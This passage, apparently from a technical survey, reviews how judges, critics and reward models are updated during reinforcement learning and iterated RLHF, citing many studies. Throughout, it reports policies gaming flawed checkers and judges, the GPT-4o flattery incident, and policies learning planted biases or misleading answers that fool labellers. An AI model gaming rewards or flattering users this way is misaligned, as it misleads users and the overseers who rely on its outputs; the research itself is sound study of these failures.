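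Wang and colleagues describe this as a mixture of outcome supervision and the judge's consistency with itself. As the published algorithm is written, though, the outcome $O$ alone determines which votes are reinforced at $\lambda = 1$. The average vote lies between −1 and 1, so it can never reverse the sign of $O$, and the algorithm then standardises the rewards across the three votes, which discards their magnitude. Every step in effect gets the label of the whole attempt, so a sensible step in a failed attempt counts as a bad one. At $\lambda = 4$, a two-to-one vote adds or subtracts 1.33, which outweighs the outcome, so the judge learns from its own majority vote.

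An experiment on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, partly fits this reading. With $\lambda$ set to 4 for the judge's reward, the judge was most accurate on individual steps (57.4%, against 55.5% at $\lambda = 1$) but least accurate at predicting outcomes (60.2%, against 62.4%). However, step accuracy was only 51.8% at $\lambda = 1/4$, where the algorithm should train the judge exactly as it does at $\lambda = 1$. Either the code differs from the description or results vary by several points between runs.

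The method also uses a language model to rewrite tasks, making them harder if the policy solves them in more than 80% of attempts and easier if it solves them in fewer than 20%. When writing an easier version, the language model is guided by a summary of the judge's criticisms. A harder version replaces the original only if it lowers the policy's success rate but keeps it above 20%, and an easier version only if it raises the rate but keeps it below 80%. The policy's success rate on one spreadsheet task rose from zero to one in eight after the rewrite added hints. A mix of successes and failures helps the policy, and also helps the judge by balancing its labels.

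Wang and colleagues compared a frozen judge with an updated one, then added the changing tasks. The computer-use tasks come from OSWorld, where agents operate ordinary desktop programs.

| What changes during training | OSWorld, familiar task types | OSWorld, new types | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | LiveBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% | 44.9% | 31.3% |
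| Policy only, frozen judge | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Policy and judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 61.8% | 40.0% |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% | 43.2% |

Training did not collapse with any frozen judge here, presumably because the policy's reward still included the outcome. Updating the judge added 4.5 and 2.5 points on ALFWorld but very little on OSWorld. On new OSWorld task types, the gain was 0.2 points on 139 tasks, which is less than one task. The familiar OSWorld tasks appear to be the training tasks, so the new types are the better test. Adapting the tasks usually helped at least as much as updating the judge.

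Large improvements in the judge sometimes led to only small improvements in the policy. In the coding experiment, the judge writes unit tests. A test is valid if every program known to be correct passes it, and the judge's reward for a valid test rises with the number of incorrect programs that fail it. Joint training raised the share of valid tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy scored only 1.2 points higher than one trained with a frozen judge.

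Policies trained only on the step scores of an already optimised judge did better than policies trained only on outcomes. This supports reusing a trained judge on tasks where outcome scripts are missing or take a lot of work to write. It does not show that the judge could have learned without such scripts, because it had learned from outcomes earlier.

### A critic that learns from the next attempt

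*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method named ECHO to train a critic, a model that helps an agent by giving it advice. The environment's own scorer rewards the policy, so the critic is not a judge in the usual sense. But it has the same problem as a frozen judge, because advice that suits a weak policy's mistakes may not suit those of a stronger one.

In each round, the policy attempts a task and the scorer gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate critiques. The policy tries again once with each critique, and the scorer marks the new attempts. The policy trains on these new scores $s_r$, while the critic's reward is

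$$g = \ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1 .$$

The critic therefore needs no labelled critiques. An improvement from 0.1 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, and one from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, so advice that fixes the last few errors earns more. All eight critiques share the same first attempt, so subtracting the group's mean cancels $s_o$ and leaves only the second attempts' scores, on a scale stretched near the top. With scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 counts 63% as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 25% on a linear scale. The stretching has no effect on tasks that are only passed or failed.

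Li and colleagues froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. These are the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Updated critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average, although the paper reports 9.25. On SciWorld, a simulator of science experiments, training with a frozen critic scored more than ten points lower than training with no critic. A 7-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern, with an average drop of 6.0 points. Training with an updated critic was 11% to 25% slower than training without a critic.

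Li and colleagues attribute the loss to staleness, but their comparison can't rule out another cause. The frozen critic seems to have been the original language model with no training as a critic, so it may have given poor advice from the start. On WebShop, the frozen version did well early and fell behind later, as we would expect if its advice had gone stale. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the updated critic pulled ahead mainly in the middle and late stages, which could equally reflect the time it needed to learn. Freezing a critic halfway through a successful run would separate the two explanations.

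Other measurements do show the critic adapting. On WebShop, the share of critiques that pointed to a specific error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late. Late in training, a second attempt improved the score by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 points without one. But the critic and the policy depend on the same scorer. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, if that scorer rewards something undesirable, the critic will learn to recommend it and the policy will learn to do it.

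### Choosing positives and negatives

Which examples are safe to use depends on which way the checker errs, so that should be established first. Answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct work, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi warn against assuming the direction of error from the type of checker alone. In one audit they cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Running known-correct solutions through the checker would reveal such defects before training.

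False acceptances are usually the greater danger. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this on a task where a program can calculate the exact quality of every answer. The policy had to name the facts behind an access-control decision. One flawed checker tested whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to list nearly everything, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the checker's score was 0.940. Random errors mainly weakened learning. The checkers rewarded the policy directly, but using the flawed checker's acceptances as positive examples would teach a judge to approve answers filled with irrelevant facts.

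| Checker's usual error | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers | Current answers that it accepts | Confirmed answers rewritten to be wrong, or rejected answers that a second checker also rejects |
| Accepts wrong answers | Accepted answers that pass a stricter check, or reference solutions | Current answers that it rejects |

When the incomplete checker is a rule like Math-Verify, a second checker can help identify which of the policy's answers are actually wrong. In Hong and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B rejected 6 of the 549 correct solutions and 491 of the 549 wrong ones. At most 1.2% of the solutions that both checkers reject can therefore be correct, compared with 27.6% of those that Math-Verify rejects. Using the solutions that both reject as negatives should be safer than relying on Math-Verify's rejections alone, although the policy may eventually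 produce answers that fool the second checker too.

If the positive examples include only solutions the rule accepts, the judge may learn to prefer the rule's format and lose its advantage over the rule. Cooper's initial training set left out 5,883 solutions that Qwen3-4B accepted and Math-Verify rejected. Many were probably correct answers in unusual forms, which a judge is meant to recognise. People could label a sample of such solutions and add the correct ones to the positive examples.

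It is most useful to hand-label the answers that the judge scores highly and the rule rejects. Each is either a correct answer that the rule wrongly rejected or an incorrect one that the judge wrongly accepted. Marking them all as negatives would teach the judge the rule's mistakes, while marking them all as positives would reward every exploit. Once labelled, both kinds are valuable training data. A rising share of incorrect answers among them is an early sign of overoptimisation.

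Training a judge on known exploits works, within limits. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, fine-tuning a judge on short strings that had fooled it cut the average number of false acceptances during later policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen without fine-tuning. A fresh search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so the policy could find new exploits in a longer run unless developers keep adding them to the judge's training data.

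When positives and negatives come from different sources, the judge may be able to tell them apart by writing style. If an assistant makes the negatives by rewriting correct solutions, it can also make positives by paraphrasing some correct solutions without changing their answers. The judge then can't succeed by recognising the assistant's style. If the checker accepts wrong answers, using reference solutions as positives carries the same risk as using expert solutions does in *rePIRL*.

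## Collecting fresh human preferences on the current policy's answers

When no program can check an answer, people have to supply the outside labels. Developers usually collect these labels through *iterated online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)*, in which they keep the judge frozen while the policy trains and replace it between rounds.

Developers deploy the current policy, often alongside older versions, and labellers choose between two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers set aside some of the new comparisons for testing and add the rest to those from earlier rounds. They train a new reward model on the combined set, then train a new policy against that reward model. They deploy the new policy if it beats the old one, then repeat the process.

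In production, this loop usually runs more than once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models.

### Continuous labelling and its problems

Researchers collected human labels on fresh behaviour before they used the method on chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The agent practised while people compared its clips and the judge trained on every comparison so far. Labels arrived fastest at the start, and the rate halved each time the number of training steps doubled. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on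 Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, so the same volley went on forever. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels for this test, so the failure came from the judge's outdated data and not from human mistakes. The test can't show how well people would have labelled the later clips.

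Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fixed the number of labels needed before the policy could write its $n$-th answer:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N-N_0)\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{M}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N is the final number, and $M$ is the total number of answers, two million. Halfway through the run, labellers have provided 75% of the $N - N_0$ labels added after the start. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind.

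After its first training, the judge was retrained 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels. Each retraining started from the original language model and used every label collected so far. If the 19 retrainings split the new labels into twenty equal parts, the first came 2.5% of the way through the run and the last came 78% of the way through, so the policy trained against a frozen judge for about the last fifth of the run.

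Fresh labels helped with summaries but not with continuing a story in a happy or descriptive style. For the stories, a policy trained with 5,000 labels on the starting model's answers did as well as one trained with 5,000 labels collected throughout training. Labellers split 50–50 on happy continuations and 52–48 on descriptive ones. For summaries, with 60,000 labels for each policy, they preferred the one trained with fresh labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the results table gives 64%.) Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs very little data to learn. They also note that results varied considerably between training runs, and that repeating runs with human labellers was expensive.

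Ziegler and colleagues found continuous collection hard to operate. A fault in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time quality control caught a careless labeller, the judge had often already been trained on that person's labels. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write only that, in fluent prose. The researchers were asleep and did not stop the run. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, and recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

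Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed the advice about batches. They trained four generations of reward models on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons, each set including all the earlier ones. Between the third and fourth generations, they measured overoptimisation with human labellers instead of a gold judge. As they weakened the KL penalty, labellers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the third reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The fourth reward model's training data included answers from three policies trained against the third. The paper does not compare this sequence with one that kept the same reward model throughout.

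### Weekly updates to a chat assistant

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same approach for open-ended conversation. At each turn, labellers saw two answers from 52-billion-parameter models, chose one and continued the conversation. The comparisons of helpfulness came in three parts:

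- 44,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model.
- 52,000 comparisons of answers chosen by an early judge, usually as the best of 16.
- 22,000 comparisons of answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

For the third part, Bai and colleagues replaced the judge and the policy about once a week for five weeks. They trained new models each time instead of continuing from the previous week's weights.

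They did this because the judge was least reliable on the answers that policy training favours. A judge is *calibrated* if the gap between two answers' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The judges for helpfulness were well calibrated on ordinary test pairs but less reliable when both answers scored highly. Such answers were rare in the training data, and the differences between them were subtler.

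To find out how soon this affects training, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a judge on each half, and used only one judge to reward the policy. The two judges' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the judge that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. This check needs no new labels, but the same labellers produced both halves, so it can't detect mistakes that all of them make.

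Sampling from the trained policy provides the missing high-scoring answers. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, so labellers have fewer differences to compare. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several versions at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different weeks. Even after training on all three parts of the data, the judge was least accurate on the newest answers. It agreed with the labellers on 74% of held-out pairs from the starting model, 70% from the selected answers and 67% from the trained policies.

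Labellers then compared the finished policies in conversation. Bai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, on which a lead of 174 points means winning 73% of the time. Policies trained with the weekly data scored clearly higher than those trained on the first two parts alone. But their training also used about 20% more data and better settings, including a judge that could read twice as much text.

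A controlled comparison kept the settings identical and the amount of data about equal. One policy's judge learned from 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, while the other's learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three parts. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy, so neither the amount of data nor the settings can explain its advantage.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because only a third of the mixture came from them. The selected answers could have produced much of the gain. The group of labellers also changed during the project and probably became more skilled, so the newer labels may have been better as well as fresher.

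### Repeated rounds in released products

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent record. It describes fifteen versions of Meta's model behind the chat characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked answers in conversations from each release. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter judge on these rankings, then trained the next policy against that judge. Before a full release, a random group of users tried the new version for a week while another group used the old one. The aim was to raise engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did so.

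The judges' accuracy shows how quickly preference data can go out of date. Annotators either read existing conversations or chatted with a character themselves. The table gives each judge's accuracy on a new batch of comparisons before and after the developers added that batch to its training data.

| New batch | Existing conversations, before | After | Annotators' own chats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
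| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

A judge one or two months old did little better than guessing on the annotators' own chats. Retraining raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points and did not make the judges worse on older data. On existing conversations from September, the first judge was 72.5% accurate and the last was 74.2%.

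Users' conversations and the product were changing along with the policy, so any of these changes could have contributed to the low starting figures. Policy training may also make the pairs harder to judge. If it removes the faults that a judge can recognise, most of the remaining differences are ones the judge can't detect.

Version 12 was trained too hard against one judge. On users' conversations, the judge preferred it to the previous version 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On internal test conversations, its win rate was only 43.7%. Among real users, breadth of use did not measurably increase, and depth of use fell by 2.9%. The model's emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again, but a threshold based on one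 failure in one product may not suit other products.

Meta had already collected human preferences in weekly batches for its general assistant. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive policies. The developers collected new preferences on the latest version's answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. They set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data to track the reward model's accuracy over time.

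Although performance improved overall, the third policy learned only from the best answers of the second and became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem, although the report gives no figures. Most controlled tests of what to carry over between rounds, including the one by Wolf and colleagues, have used simulated labellers.

### Deciding what to label in each round

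None of these projects varied only the size of a round. Stiennon and colleagues added about 5,000 to 31,000 comparisons per generation, and Bai and colleagues averaged about 4,400 a week.

A comparison of two studies favours collecting preferences in several moderate batches over one large one. In the summarisation study, doubling the number of comparisons raised the judge's accuracy by about 1.1 points. In Meta's character product, adding the latest batch raised accuracy on similar comparisons by at least 12 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, a 12-point gain would take about 2,000 times as much data, though the two tasks are different and the trend wouldn't continue that far.

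Developers can also measure how outdated the judge is without collecting extra labels, by testing it on each new batch of human preferences before training it on that batch. If its accuracy has hardly fallen, they can delay collecting the next batch.

#### Which versions to sample from

The judge has to rank the current policy's answers against each other, so it needs pairs in which both answers come from that policy. These pairs are the hardest to label. In the summarisation project, the most skilled labellers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, while the least skilled agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, which paired two varied samples from a single trained policy. The helpfulness judge in *Llama 2* ranked 81% of pairs correctly when labellers had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

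Comparing a current answer with an older one is easier and also measures progress. Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy. They used the choices to measure how often labellers preferred the current policy, then added the same labels to the judge's training data.

A round can include both pairs of answers from the same policy and pairs from different sources. Nearly half of the roughly 17,600 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues added for their last judge were between two answers from the same trained policy. Most of the others involved different models or human-written summaries. They chose this mixture without a systematic plan, so its proportions are an untested example.

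#### Keeping the answers varied

Popular topics dominate real conversations, so even a large batch can be repetitive. Nie and colleagues grouped prompts by meaning and removed near-duplicates. They limited any one character to 3% of the conversations and reserved at least 10% for opening turns. Answers came from several policies or from instructions to rewrite an answer in a particular way. They also discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the judge would not learn to rely on either.

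A sampling *temperature* chosen for the first round may give too little variety by the third. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, and *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* reports that reinforcement learning raised the best temperature for finding high-scoring answers to between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers per prompt.

Higher temperatures still leave variety to chance, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises as an inefficient use of samples. But choosing what to label more deliberately does not always help. Christiano and colleagues trained three judges and asked people about the clips on which the judges disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

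#### Keeping labellers' standards constant

If labellers become stricter between rounds, the judge receives contradictory examples. Asking labellers to compare answers instead of rating them removes part of the problem. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing policy.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked for drift directly. Most of their batches included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones, and they tracked how often labellers preferred the model's. The rate stayed roughly constant. Detecting a small shift this way takes many comparisons. With 400 per batch and a rate near 50%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a shift of less than about seven points could be chance.

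Developers also have to decide whose standard the labellers should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term *extension* for having labellers stand in for the designers' judgement. Its main example is InstructGPT (2022), for which OpenAI tended to reject prospective labellers who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead let labellers decide what "helpful" meant and selected them for their writing quality. Their labellers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

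Either approach can work, but switching approaches between rounds would make old and new labels inconsistent. Nie and colleagues say new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones because their guidelines stayed largely unchanged.

Having several people label the same pair is most useful for test data. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, training raised the judge's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, which made the training seem almost useless. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Judges trained on single labels did as well on this test as judges trained only on unanimous labels. When the labeling budget is limited, it is therefore better to collect one label for each training pair and several for each test pair. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual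 accuracy may need stricter agreement in training as well.

### Mistakes that labellers pass on to both models

Asking labellers to repeat old comparisons can show that their standards have changed, but it can't reveal a mistake they have always made or one they make only on the new policy's answers. The judge and the policy can both learn such a mistake.

The clearest case with real labellers comes from the summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. Their policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and these made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they preferred a summary that repeated the first three sentences of the source text to the policies' summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for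 news.

The researchers wanted summaries in new words, but their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Checking for copied text is also a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Copying did keep most summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written examples.

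The labellers were therefore rewarding only part of what the researchers wanted. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, they also agreed with each other slightly more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). The difference is close to the margin of error, but a habit shared among labellers would produce a difference like this.

Fresh labels did not correct the habit, because the same people supplied them. These labellers also judged the final policies, so the 64% and 65% preferences for policies trained on fresh labels show that the labellers liked their summaries more, not that the summaries were better by the researchers' standard. The same caution applies to the assistant comparisons by Bai and colleagues, which used labellers from the same group for training and testing.

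#### How a small bias grows

Suppose people choose a flattering wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wrong answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. As in the two-answer model, the log-odds of the wrong answer shift by this lead divided by $\beta$, so its odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 58. A policy that initially gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would end up giving it 87% of the time. A slight preference among labellers can therefore become the policy's usual behaviour, even though the judge has learned their preferences perfectly.

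Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 60% more precise but does not move it towards 50%. Taking the majority of three independent labels increases the error, because the majority prefers the wrong answer 65% of the time. With the same $\beta$, the policy would then give that answer about 98% of the time. Majority voting helps when labellers make random mistakes, but not when most of them make the same mistake.

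It is therefore important to find out whether a fault comes from the judge or the labels. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers edit summaries to improve them, then tested whether other people and the judge preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter judge did so only 63% of the time. Here the labellers were right more often than the judge, so more labels on such pairs could help. In the copying case, the judge had learned what the labellers wanted, and more labels collected under the same instructions would have reinforced the copying.

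#### Persuasion and flattery

Conversation gives a policy more ways to win approval without being right. Bai and colleagues told their labellers that lying is not helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. Labellers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. When the judge was most confidently wrong on a separate set of test questions, it typically scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written those answers, so the judge's unfamiliarity with human-written text may also have contributed to these mistakes.

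A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

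Before release, the update scored well on existing test sets, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. User approval was part of both the reward and the release test, so the test was likely to miss anything that users wrongly approved of.

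The incident was not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that separated the causes. It does show that approval from real people can mislead both training and testing within one update. OpenAI's account does not describe several rounds of retraining on users' ratings, so how much the error would have grown over further rounds is unknown.

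The deceptive refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments are a simulated counterpart, but a gold judge can't show how often such refusals would deceive people.

#### Checking the labellers on current answers

A developer can test for persuasion by having experts, with more time and access to sources, judge some of the same pairs as the ordinary labellers. The sample should include answers from both the starting policy and the current one. If the labellers make more errors on the current policy's answers, the policy has probably learned something that fools them. If errors are equally common on both, the problem is more likely to be the instructions or the task. With 400 pairs from each policy and an error rate near 25%, the difference has a standard error of about three percentage points, so only a rise of more than about six points would be convincing.

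Changing the task can also make labellers harder to fool. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to write down what each summary seemed to say before they read the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking people to describe or correct an answer's faults instead of only choosing the best answer. A described fault is easier to verify than a preference alone, and developers can look for it in the next round's answers.

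## Carrying data, reward models and policies from round to round

After a few rounds, developers have several batches of preferences, a reward model for each batch and a series of trained policies. They can reuse all of this in the next round or almost none of it. Wolf and colleagues tested these choices one at a time, with a gold judge in place of human labellers.

### Ten options in one experiment

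The policy was the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the gold judge had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold judge picked the better answer to each. A new reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint, then learned from these preferences, and the policy trained against it. Most configurations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. One run took about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold judge to grade the results.

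| What to carry over | Option | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Latest batch only | Cheap, and closest to the current policy | Discards old lessons |
| | All batches pooled | Keeps old lessons and gives the most data | Judge training costs more each round |
| | Fixed-size sample of all batches | Keeps some old lessons at constant cost | Leaves most labels unused |
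| Reward model | Latest only | Only one model to run | Nothing offsets its errors |
| | Mean score of all | Errors may cancel out | Every model has to run, including outdated ones |
| | Lowest score of all | An exploit has to fool every model | One mistaken model can block a good answer |
| | Averaged weights | Combines the models but runs only one | The average may lose what each model learned |
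| Policy's starting point | Original model | Leaves old exploits behind | Repeats earlier training |
| | Last policy | Keeps all progress | Keeps the exploits too |
| | Interpolated weights | Keeps part of the progress | Keeps part of the exploits |

### Pooling, replacing or sampling preferences

Wolf and colleagues compared the data options while always using the latest reward model and restarting the policy from the original model. Pooling gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than using the latest batch alone. All three avoided the collapse seen in the first round at divergences above about 200.

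Pooling provides both older data and more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, while the fixed-size sample and the latest batch held 1,000 each. The fixed-size sample also included old comparisons, but its advantage over the latest batch was small, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data. That fits the finding in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that more training data reduces overoptimisation within a single round.

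Forgetting did much more harm in the two-answer model. But four rounds leave little time for an exploit to disappear from the data, be forgotten and return.

Pooling needs no extra labels, but training the judge takes more compute. Over four rounds, the reward models train on a total of ten batches' worth of data instead of four, and over ten rounds, they train on 55 instead of ten.

A toy experiment suggests that old data matters more in long runs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trained a policy to choose a point in a ten-dimensional space while a small neural network learned to score its choices. The network received five new labelled points in each of 4,000 iterations. The policy reliably approached the optimum when the network trained on the full history, but not when it trained on only the latest 1, 50 or 500 points.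 Widening the network from 32 to 256 units per layer also largely solved the problem, even with only 50 points in memory.

In the failure that Gauthier and colleagues describe, the policy moves from one overrated region to the next. Fewer overrated regions remain with more old data, or with a larger model that can fit more regions at once.

A growing pool also dilutes the newest batch, which makes up a quarter of the data in round four and a tenth in round ten. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) avoids this when training a judge to tell expert answers from the policy's. Each refit gives half the total weight to the initial data and half to a buffer of recent answers with matching expert ones, so the recent data keeps its influence however long the run lasts.

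#### When the old comparisons mislead

Pooling also preserves any misleading pattern in the early data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, planted such a pattern by training a 7-billion-parameter policy so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human labellers, ranked the answers by quality. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The reward model learned to favour the word, and the share of answers containing it rose from 19% to 100%.

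Hahm and colleagues then tried the method that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which pools the data and restarts the policy from the initial model. Each round added 2,560 comparisons to the original 5,120. The word spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and the loop largely suppressed it only in the fifth. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

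The delay occurred because the original pairs stayed in the pool. The new batches came from a policy that used the word almost every time, so both answers in a pair usually contained it and the preference no longer rewarded it. But even if the new batches had contained no misleading pairs, the misleading share of the pool would have fallen only to 27%, 21%, 16% and then 14% over the next four rounds.

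Training the judge on only the latest batch would remove the old pairs, but it would not teach the judge to ignore the word. That requires comparisons in which the better answer lacks the word. The policy has almost stopped producing such answers, so developers who suspect this kind of pattern need to collect those comparisons deliberately.

### Combining reward models

With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights worked about as well as using the latest model alone, but neither worked as well as pooling the data.

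Ensembles had looked more promising in single-round training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) found that cautious use of an ensemble, together with a small KL penalty, prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. The members of such an ensemble learn from similar data, so disagreement between them suggests that an answer is unlike that data. In Wolf and colleagues' ensembles, each member came from a different round. By round four, three of the four models had not been trained on the latest batch, so their disagreement with the newest model might only mean that they were out of date.

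With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the mean and the lowest score improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. An ensemble of larger models could therefore be a reasonable substitute for pooling if developers have kept old reward models but can no longer use the preferences they were trained on, for instance because they had to delete users' data.

Taking the lowest score can go wrong because separately trained reward models may score answers on different scales. If one model's scores run five points below the others', the lowest score will nearly always be that model's, and the rest of the ensemble will have almost no effect. Standardising each model's scores on a shared set of answers fixes this.

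Merging also can't remove an error that all the models share. Hahm and colleagues tested averaged weights on their planted bias in a single round, and the word again ended up in 100% of answers. Two other methods for making reward models more robust limited it to 59% and 67% of answers, but their policies beat the initial policy only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for averaged weights.

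Gauthier and colleagues instead use the previous reward model to correct the new one's scores. If retraining lowers an answer's score from $r_{t-1}$ to $r_t$, the old model probably overrated it, and the new one may still overrate it somewhat. In its simplest form, their method adds a multiple of $r_t - r_{t-1}$ to the new score, which lowers it further. They tested a version for pairwise preferences on a 1-billion-parameter policy whose reward model updated continuously. On a test of truthfulness, its answers won 242 comparisons against ordinary training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that could consult the simulated labeller directly won 440 and lost 256, so the change between two reward models captures only part of the error.

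### Restarting or continuing the policy

Starting each round from the last policy saves training, but it carries forward the effects of every earlier reward model. Suppose each round trains to the optimum of its objective, with the KL penalty measured from the policy that began the round. Each round then multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{r_k/\beta}$, up to normalisation. After four rounds,

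$$\pi_4(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4}{\beta}\Big) \quad\text{if the policy continues,}$$

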